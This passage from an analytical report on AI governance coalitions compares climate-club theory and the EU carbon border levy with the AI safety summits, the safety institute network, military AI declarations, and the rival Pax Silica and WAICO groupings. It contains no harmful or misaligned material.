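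*Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) lets outsiders retaliate with the same tariff. The basic argument can be shown with N equal countries, k of which belong to the club. Each country gains g by taxing one partner's goods and loses h when one partner taxes its goods. Tariffs prevent some beneficial trade, so h is larger than g.

A member exchanges tariffs with the N - k countries outside. If it left, it would exchange them with the k - 1 members that remained. The tariff war therefore changes its incentive to stay by

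(h - g)(2k - N - 1),

which is positive only when k is greater than (N + 1)/2. In a world of 15 countries, a member of a club of five is in a tariff war with ten countries and could reduce that to four by leaving. A member of a club of twelve fights three countries and would face eleven if it left. Penalties hold a large club together and pull a small one apart.

The two economists then simulated world trade with 15 unequal regions and checked all 32,767 possible clubs. Penalties helped only when a club accounted for well over half of world GDP. Having no club at all was also a stable outcome in every scenario with retaliation. In most scenarios, a club that was stable without tariffs would have collapsed if its members had introduced them. With a 2 percent tariff and emissions that did $25 of damage per ton, the United States would have lost about $10 billion by starting a club alone, and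 China about $30 billion.

Hagen and Schneider report in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection* that trade penalties could not work without both Europe and the United States in the club. In *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions* (2022), they still see a use for the threat of penalties, which can keep members from leaving a global club.

An AI coalition's strength depends on its share of the supply of whatever each side could cut off. The United States and its allies are in a strong position if a dispute is limited to chips, but a much weaker one if it spreads to rare earths, most of which China refines. A group too small to withstand retaliation could start with common rules and shared safety research, and withhold nothing from outsiders until it had grown.

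### Europe's carbon border levy

The European Union has run something close to a real test. From October 2023, importers of goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser had to report the carbon emitted in making them, and since January 2026 they have had to pay for it. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid abroad, so a foreign government that prices carbon at home can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe.

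Several governments have moved in that direction. India adopted rules for a carbon market in 2023, Brazil passed a law to create one in December 2024, and Turkey followed in July 2025. China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. It is hard to say how much of this the levy caused. The link is clearest for Turkey, which sells heavily to the EU and whose government has publicly linked its plans to the levy. It is less clear for China, whose market began in 2021, and for Brazil, where politicians had debated a market for years.

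The levy also met organised opposition. The BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes Brazil, India and China, condemned such measures as discriminatory at its 2024 and 2025 summits. Russia, another member, filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025. Brazil, India and China built or extended carbon markets while joining in the protests, so their compliance was not visible from the summit declarations alone.

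The EU had less success in 2012, when it tried to make foreign airlines pay for the emissions of flights to and from Europe. Twenty-six countries, including the United States, China and Russia, threatened to retaliate, and China held back orders from the aircraft maker Airbus. The EU postponed the charge for intercontinental flights. This fits the finding that a club must be large to withstand retaliation, but two episodes can't establish it, and intercontinental flights raise legal questions that steel does not.

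Nordhaus preferred a single tariff on everything from non-members, because it forces each government to choose between joining and staying out. The levy is instead based on carbon content, a difference that matters for AI. Nordhaus expected such charges to bring in few participants, since most emissions come from goods and electricity that never cross a border. The new carbon markets are only weak evidence against him so far, because a government can open a market and still keep the carbon price very low.

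An AI coalition that followed the European model would give outsiders credit for equivalent rules of their own. Karsia might earn access to more chips with each safeguard that inspectors could confirm, even if it never became a member. It would then have less reason to found a rival coalition. But a government might adopt only the easiest safeguards, gain the access they earned and stop there.

### Admitting states one at a time

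Nordhaus took the terms as fixed and asked who would accept them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, consider the order in which states join. A large founding group usually has to settle for terms its least willing members can accept. If the most committed states form the group and admit others in order of how much cooperation each wants, they can set stricter rules at the start. Latecomers then have to accept rules they would have weakened as founders. Downs and colleagues support the argument with the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

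Gilligan (2004) replies that important institutions didn't grow this way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, included India from 1948 even though India was highly protectionist, and later made it easy for its members' former colonies to join. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with thirty-nine members, and its designers wanted as many as possible. Gilligan argues that admitting more members need not weaken a group if each can adopt rules of different strictness. But a larger membership may make later cooperation harder. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether this happened in the GATT and the WTO, where members decide by consensus, so each new member is another possible veto.

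Both sides could be right about different AI rules. Members could regulate chatbots in schools more or less strictly without doing each other much harm, but differing over the most dangerous systems would be unsafe because developers could move to whichever member had the weakest rules. For those systems, a small group with strict rules is the better start.

When a coalition admits states in sequence, those still waiting are harmed by exclusion and may build a rival coalition, especially if they doubt that their turn will come. The founders could reduce that risk by publishing an admission test that outsiders can pass and giving notice before they change it.

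Such a test is hard to write for AI. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think current evaluations can certify a system as safe, so no state could prove that its models are safe, though it could prove that it makes its developers submit to audits. Their proposed treaty relies on such audits, under an international network of safety institutes with authority to pause development. They also report that some researchers would revise computation thresholds every couple of months. If the test changed that often, a law passed to meet one version might already fail the next.

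### Friends first

Written criteria may also have less influence on admission than founders acknowledge. In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), the political scientist Christina Davis argues that states run many international organisations like social clubs, with vague entry rules that let members choose their friends and keep out their rivals. In her statistical analysis, states with aligned foreign policies are more likely to belong to the same economic organisations, even after she accounts for how much they trade.

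During the Cold War, economic clubs admitted some states that did not fit their principles and kept others out. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of market economies, describes its members as committed to democracy, but two of its founders in 1961, Portugal and Spain, were dictatorships. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was built for market economies, but it admitted communist Poland, Romania and Hungary between 1967 and 1973, when Western governments hoped to loosen those countries' ties to Moscow. In 1986 the Soviet Union asked only for observer status in the GATT, and the members refused.

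Some of this pattern may have innocent causes. Allies often have similar laws and economies, so they would pass many of the same tests anyway. Statistical controls can't capture every similarity. Members of an AI coalition would also have good reason to prefer partners they trust, since they might share model weights or details of security flaws.

Even so, a rival government that knows this history will expect admission to an AI coalition to depend on friendship, whatever the charter says. In the worked example, Karsia's choice depends on whether it believes it could get in. If it thinks the members would reject it after it had paid for all the inspections, it will treat joining as impossible and support a rival coalition if r exceeds k, which is an easier condition to meet. Promises of openness won't do much to change that belief. Founders could be more convincing if they let an independent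 body judge applications, and more convincing still if they admitted an unfriendly state that had passed the test.

### How rival institutions begin

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane argue that states turn to other institutions only when they are unhappy with an existing one and cannot change it from within. If another body would suit them better, they can move the issue there. If none exists, they may found one to challenge the existing rules. Morse and Keohane call this competitive regime creation.

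Germany, Denmark and Spain led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009. They already belonged to the International Energy Agency, but thought it favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. The older agency admitted only OECD members, while the new one was open to every member of the United Nations. Seventy-five states signed its statute on the first day, including many that the older agency's entry rule had kept out.

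The designers of an AI coalition can draw two warnings from this. Members who lose every argument may found a rival institution, so excluding adversaries does not remove that risk. A narrow entry rule also leaves out many states that another organization, such as China's World AI Cooperation Organization, could recruit. The older energy agency eventually offered non-members a looser form of association, beginning with China, Indonesia and Thailand in 2015. By then the two agencies had agreed to work together, so rival institutions can come to cooperate.

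Whether two AI blocs could later merge is harder to predict, because the founders of each would have positions to protect. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies a mathematical model in which blocs can sign agreements with other blocs. Once every player belongs to one overall agreement, it lasts. Reaching that agreement is less certain, because the players share its gains relative to the situation in which they sign it, and those who would do badly from signing now can hold out for a better moment. In an earlier version with four players, two pairs formed and dissolved in turn for ever without signing the overall agreement. Heitzig's revised rules exclude a cycle on a fixed schedule, but he leaves open whether players could cycle at random.

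The model also assumes that players can pay one another any amount to make a deal acceptable. Governments with rival AI programmes would find that difficult, because an outsider might most want the chips or AI models that the members formed their coalition to withhold.

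## AI safety summits, safety institutes and military AI declarations

The groups of states focused most directly on AI safety withhold very little from outsiders. Their members sign declarations, compare ways of testing models and publish much of what they learn, so an outsider loses some influence but keeps its supply of chips. If Gruber and Nordhaus are right about why states join clubs, outsiders should feel little pressure to join these groups and have little reason to retaliate against them. China, the most important outsider, has signed some of the declarations and declined others. The United States, which helped to found the groups, has issued some of the sharpest refusals.

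### Who signed at the four summits

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), twenty-eight countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to cooperate on research, while each kept its own approach to regulation. Democracy was not a condition of attendance, since China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates took part, but Russia was absent.

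China's invitation to the UK AI summit caused a row in Britain. The former prime minister Liz Truss urged the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to reconsider it and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). She also doubted that China would abide by anything agreed there. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it made Britain look weak. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, replied that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, as HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* recounts. The critics wanted to select guests by their values and reliability, while the government wanted to include the countries that could build dangerous systems, whatever it thought of them.

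Sunak applied both tests, on different days. China backed the declaration on the first day, but Reuters reported that its representatives took no part in the second day's talks, where a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with AI companies to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes them as working with other governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had the capabilities, so a lack of aligned interests is the likelier reason for its absence. India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were also outside the smaller group.

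The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a broader statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to evade human oversight. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) notes that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. Its reasons are unclear.

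At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the summit's declaration and the United States and the UK refused. The French hosts had shifted the emphasis towards economic opportunity. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation. The two countries therefore refused for different reasons, which a list of signatories would not show.

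| Summit | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, which was absent; China was not part of the separate testing agreement |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended the ministers' meeting |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and the UK |
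| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations at first, including the United States, China and Russia | None of the leading AI powers |

The New Delhi declaration had the widest support and contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The number of countries and organisations supporting it later rose to 91. This roughly fits the climate club model, which would suggest that nearly everyone will join when membership requires nothing of them. By 2026 the summit series hardly excluded anyone, so we can no longer learn much about exclusion from it.

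### What China's signature changed

After China signed the declaration at Bletchley, it was still left out of the testing group, and the United States did not loosen the chip controls it had tightened two weeks earlier. Signing had its clearest effects inside China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces these effects using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents.

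At the summit, the UK and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who chaired one of the roundtables, responded that every country should have one and that they should work as a network, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Over the next year, a group of well-connected Chinese experts pressed for a Chinese counterpart. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, but didn't specify which risks it meant.

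At the Seoul summit, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger action. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at the time, and two others signed later. China's industry alliance then drew up its own version, and many more Chinese companies signed that one. The seventeen signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

The Bletchley summit was only partly responsible for China's interest in AI safety. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and a government committee called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control. Singer and colleagues think that foreign meetings made the subject more respectable in Beijing and gave these experts a model to copy. That seems plausible, although the interviewees had an interest in presenting their own campaign as important. If China had been excluded from Bletchley,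 as Truss wanted, the experts might still have succeeded, but later.

### The network China is not in

The safety institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them, and ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out that China had not yet designated a national institute.

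This explains only part of China's absence. The network also admitted "government mandated offices" (Government of Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024), and several institutions linked to the Chinese government were doing similar work, so the founders could probably have invited one of them.

China presented its counterpart three months later, at the Paris summit. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't seem to test models itself, though some of its member institutions do. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget, and only an English-language website. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", perhaps because the two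 names are meant for different audiences.

CnAISDA has no foreign members and its stated purpose is to talk to foreign institutes, so it is probably not meant to rival the network. China may have been motivated more by status than by safety, and Singer and colleagues suspect that a wish to take part in global discussions explains most of the official support. Even so, China's response to being excluded is close to compliance without membership.

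China has not joined the network, which had the same ten members when it met in San Diego in December 2025 and again in Seoul in 2026. India announced its own institute in January 2025 and is not a member either, though it has friendlier relations with the founders than China does. The network may have stopped growing, so China's absence is weaker evidence of deliberate exclusion than it first appears.

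The members' work is mostly technical. In an early exercise they tested models together, using software that the British and Singaporean institutes had developed. In 2026 they completed their first guidance on best practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, make their results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

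Outsiders can read this guidance and use much of the software, but they miss early results, contacts, and details too dangerous to publish. The Canadian institute, for example, argues that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold test material on biological or cyber weapons. An outsider with capable laboratories can do without most of this private information, which may be why exclusion has harmed China so little and provoked so little reaction.

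### Declarations on military AI

None of the main declarations on military AI is binding. The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and reissued it that November. Endorsing states promise to review the legality of AI weapons, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Any state may endorse the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

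The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Dutch hosted the first a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and did not invite Russia. They did invite China, which signed the summit's call to action.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
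| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes, as its author | No | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No | No |

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) cites China's refusal to sign the Seoul blueprint as a sign that countries without liberal values are unlikely to join agreements on AI. But the blueprint included language on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in November 2024, two months after China declined to sign, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use them. Xi may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the concession directly to Washington, where he could get credit for it. Neither agreement provides for inspections,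 so this shows that China is flexible about where it makes promises but not much about whether it keeps them.

The other event is the American refusal to sign in A Coruña. As in the first case, liberal values did not secure a signature. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments there were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared limiting themselves while adversaries did not. Some delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe.

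Russia is a better candidate for real resistance. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2 for a resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and China did not join them. But Russia had opposed new rules on autonomous weapons in UN talks for years before it was not invited to the summit in The Hague, so exclusion may have hardened its position but cannot have created it.

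### Resisting, or going elsewhere

China's main alternative has been the United Nations, where every state has a seat. In March 2024 China supported an American-led General Assembly resolution on safe AI, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries use AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

In August 2025 the Assembly also agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every member state, with the first two planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states, including China and many American allies, approved them, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

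One could call this soft balancing, though there are reasons to doubt it. China has more support in the General Assembly than it would in a network of ten institutes, and moving a subject there reduces American influence over it, which fits Morse and Keohane's account of rival institutions. But China preferred the UN long before Bletchley, so exclusion does not explain the preference. Voting for a panel also takes little effort, and a body that includes Germany and Japan is an odd choice for opposing the West.

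CnAISDA's launch document treats the two routes as compatible, with governments consulting mainly at the UN while the safety institutes exchange methods. This suggests that China mostly turned to other forums without trying to damage the ones it had left. It reacted more sharply when more was at stake. Xi announced China's 2023 governance initiative, which opposed technological barriers, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. He must have planned the speech earlier, but the chip controls are still a more likely grievance than not being invited to a testing workshop.

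### What a thousand documents can show

Some researchers doubt that AI governance is splitting into camps. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a study at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy that analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. The bodies include the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The study found that very different bodies shared priorities such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection, and help for workers whose jobs change, although the researchers had expected fragmentation along geopolitical lines.

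The bodies often pursue the same aim by different means. On transparency, for instance, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC stresses having human officials authorise decisions, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov calls this functional equivalence and argues that governments could cooperate by accepting each other's methods instead of demanding identical rules. Europe's carbon levy similarly credits carbon prices paid abroad.

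Turbov also argues that the agreement should last because each body reached it independently while facing the same problems. It is unclear how independent they were, since the same states belong to many of these bodies and, as he notes, the G20 had endorsed the OECD's AI principles as a baseline by 2024. Some of the agreement probably came from copying, which can still be useful but gives less reason to expect the agreement to survive a quarrel.

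Documents are good evidence of what governments are willing to be seen supporting, and of how that changes, but poor evidence of what governments do. Officials write joint texts so that everyone can sign, so they leave out subjects on which states would clash. Turbov's list of shared priorities, for example, omits access to advanced chips and control of the most powerful models. A researcher who had only the Bletchley Declaration would see China and the United States in agreement, and would miss the second day's guest list and the chip controls. To learn whether states are splitting into camps, a researcher would have to compare the documents with export licences, budgets and shared test results.

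### When the founders leave

The states that began the safety agenda have since weakened it. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI order within hours of taking office in January 2025. In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies wrote a code of conduct that covered tests for dangerous capabilities, but Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" does not appear in the group's 2025 AI statement.

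The safety institutes also changed their names and priorities. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and took on the task of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The United States had committed $11 million to the institute network, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled. In December 2025 the network removed "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator.

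Kraus attributes much, but not all, of the retreat to Trump. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict European rules for general-purpose models, and France had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. Governments became more worried about missing the economic gains. Their opposition had nothing to do with excluding China or being excluded by anyone.

Some of the work has continued under the new names. The network published its first guidance after the name change, and the British institute still tests models. Washington also took up part of the subject again in 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a June executive order that began to set up voluntary, classified evaluations of cyber risks.

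Anyone counting absences therefore has to check whether each state was excluded or chose to stay out. At Paris, Britain, which had hosted the first summit, and the United States, the leading AI power, did not sign the declaration, though no one had excluded them. When a coalition's members drop their own commitments, China has little reason to meet those commitments, but it also has less to fear from the coalition.

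### Safety research that rivals could share

A state can stay outside a coalition and still work with its members on particular problems. During the Cold War, for example, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

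Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which kinds of AI safety research would be least dangerous to share. They identify four risks:

- The research might make AI systems everywhere more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both safer and more useful.
- It might help the rival more than it helps the state that is ahead.
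- It might reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or knowledge about biological weapons.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

They judge verification and shared protocols to be easier than the other areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Such a check need not reveal anything new about how to build the system. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or common standards for safety frameworks, mostly record what both sides already know.

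Verification still carries risks. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips can also observe its security systems, and a partner who helps design the checking software could hide a flaw in it that lets them cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory with sensors of a type and resolution agreed in advance. An AI inspection could similarly be limited to the one fact in dispute.

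They consider joint evaluations and shared infrastructure harder. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon requires knowledge of the weapon, and computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous models. This is a problem for the institute network, whose main work is joint testing. Its founders have technical as well as political reasons to be cautious about China.

McBride and Thierer object to agreements with rivals more generally. They argue that states cheat when their security is at stake, that nobody will grant the deep access needed to detect it, and that limits on American developers would let others catch up. This is a strong argument against a treaty that relies on trust, but a weaker one against work on verification, which aims to make trust less necessary. McBride and Thierer themselves call dialogue on AI safety wise. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to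 in China on AI?*, Sheehan doubts that either government will restrain its developers in return for a promise from the other, but thinks that exchanges about new risks and testing methods could still improve what each does at home.

The practical obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Asia Society points out that neither government has a body that is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models and can also negotiate about them. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the academy and could discourage American researchers from dealing with it. Singapore, a member of the institute network, has nevertheless worked with the academy on probing AI systems for weaknesses.

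## Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

While the safety institutes compared ways of testing models, the United States and China each formed a larger group of states around AI. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. In July 2026, China and 28 other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. AI safety seems to have had little to do with who joined either group. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* calls WAICO a counterweight to Pax Silica, but the dates do not support the view that it was simply a response to Pax Silica.

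### How the two groups grew

| Date | Event | States taking part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Xi Jinping launches the Global AI Governance Initiative | None, since it was a Chinese statement |
| 26 July 2025 | China proposes WAICO | None yet |
| 12 December 2025 | First states sign the Pax Silica Declaration | 7 |
| 20 February 2026 | India joins Pax Silica | 10 |
| 25 June 2026 | Second Pax Silica summit issues a statement on AI opportunity | 35 |
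| 16 July 2026 | First states sign the WAICO agreement | 29 |
| August 2026 | Both groups have grown | Pax Silica 25, WAICO 38 |
| 6 November 2026 | China ratifies the WAICO agreement | 1 of 38 |
| 15 November 2026 | Pax Silica members sign the San Francisco Declaration | 10 |

The Global AI Governance Initiative was a list of principles. It asked states that supply AI abroad to respect other countries' sovereignty, as Stanciuc notes in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an organisation to pursue similar aims, and Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. A month before the signing, Beijing was still inviting all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

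Pax Silica began with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed, then India. The EU signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF, an American technology think tank, counts 25 signatories by August in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two counts agree if Taiwan participates without having signed.

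WAICO added members quickly after its founding. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). But signing is only the first step. China's legislature approved the agreement in November, while WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the agreement among that day's votes, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of the 38 to approve it.

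### Is Pax Silica a safety coalition?

Pax Silica's founding text is mostly about trade. In the version that Australia's Department of Industry published as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories agree to work together on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models. They also agree to depend less on unreliable suppliers and to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They call trustworthy systems essential to their security but do not promise to test models, license training runs or report accidents, so a state could meet every term of the declaration without having any policy on AI safety.

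Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, has argued against putting restrictions first. At the June summit he said governments should approach AI through the "lens of opportunity", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The summit's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, signed by 35 countries and published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supported regulation that promotes growth and makes it easier for companies to deploy AI. When India joined Pax Silica, the American announcement contrasted the two countries' approach with "fear-based" regulation elsewhere, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026).

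However, Helberg also told the summit that his government thinks of danger in terms of cyber security and critical infrastructure. He said it had carefully managed the release of advanced models to protect friendly countries from attack. Two weeks earlier, Washington had suspended foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. At the San Francisco meeting in November, officials proposed a working group on AI security and resilience. A UAE minister there discussed how to secure models with the president of the cyber security company CrowdStrike, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Protecting models from theft is a real safety measure because a thief can remove their safeguards.

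Still, the members mostly want to keep technology from particular people, however carefully those people would use it. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the San Francisco Declaration, which treats a technology as sensitive if "hostile actors" could use it to get ahead in weapons or spying, or to put economic pressure on the signatories. The declaration also covers technology whose misuse could threaten the signatories' security. The signatories set no standard of careful use that would earn an outsider access, so a government could test its models thoroughly and still be considered hostile. A partner could also be careless without losing its status.

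Pax Silica therefore seems to admit countries whose governments trust each other and that have something useful to contribute to the supply chain. But this doesn't fully explain its membership. Bean reports criticism that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico, and Canada has minerals, AI laboratories and its own safety institute. Perhaps Canada's trade dispute with the Trump administration mattered more.

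Pax Silica is more a technology-security coalition than a safety-based one. It can help show how states react when a powerful group forms without them. It is much weaker evidence of how they would react to a group they could join by making their AI safer, because Pax Silica has never offered China that route.

The benefits of membership are fairly modest. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, mentions shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and Helberg has announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed partners' AI goods through Panama. The declaration is not binding, and membership does not guarantee access to chips, as the November export rule showed.

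### Did Pax Silica cause WAICO?

Li proposed WAICO about twenty weeks before the first states signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so Pax Silica cannot have caused the proposal, although governments sometimes react to coalitions they expect. Three days before Li spoke, the Trump administration had published an AI action plan that promised to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. But three days is very little time to design an organisation, and China had already set out the main ideas in 2023. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

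There is little sign that Pax Silica made WAICO form sooner or grow larger. China held the signing during its annual AI conference in Shanghai, a year after Li proposed the organization at the same event, so the date would have suited China whatever the United States did. The states that signed at the end of July did so two weeks before Reuters reported that the United States might make countries choose between the groups.

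Chip controls are a more convincing cause because the October 2022 controls came a year before Xi's initiative. Financial Express links China's complaints about the misuse of national security mainly to these controls. WAICO cannot supply the chips China lacks, but it can bring China customers and diplomatic support from states that worry about depending on American technology.

China also had reason to resent the existing groups. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, committed its members to human rights and shared democratic values. China could not have joined unless it changed its political system or the members overlooked their principles. The G7 also wrote its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers without China.

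China might have founded something like WAICO even without the controls or the clubs. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) note in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that by 2021 researchers were already describing China's ambition to write AI rules rather than follow other countries' rules. The controls and the clubs probably made that ambition more urgent and gave China a better argument to use with other governments.

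WAICO was proposed before Pax Silica launched and could have prompted it, but China's restrictions on rare earth exports, imposed twice in 2025, are a likelier motive. WAICO had no members yet, while the American initiative deals with minerals, factories and shipping. The State Department said at its launch that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", according to VOA.

### A Chinese study of fifteen AI bodies

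Guey and colleagues compared WAICO, while it was still a proposal, with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, and the fifth works at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They declare no competing interests. Their affiliations are a reason to look closely at their judgments, which readers can do because they published all their scores.

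They first sorted the fifteen by how they admit members:

- Values-gated: GPAI, the G7 code, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the network of safety institutes.
- Capability-gated: the OECD's AI principles.
- Regional: the EU AI Act and the African Union and ASEAN documents.
- Universal-open: WAICO, the 2023 initiative, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the new UN panel and dialogue.

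They describe the remaining three, the Bletchley and Seoul summits and a BRICS statement, simply as clubs.

Next, they scored how strongly each founding text emphasises certain principles, with 0 for no emphasis, 0.5 for some and 1 for strong emphasis. They combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) - (rights + safety).

WAICO scores +2.0, the 2023 initiative +1.5, the UN panel and dialogue 0, and the EU AI Act -2.0. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO combines three features no established global body had combined before: membership for any sovereign state, no test of values, and a focus on development. They see it as the start of a second pole in AI governance, but gave it only one point out of five for organisation because it had no published charter, budget or voting rules at that stage.

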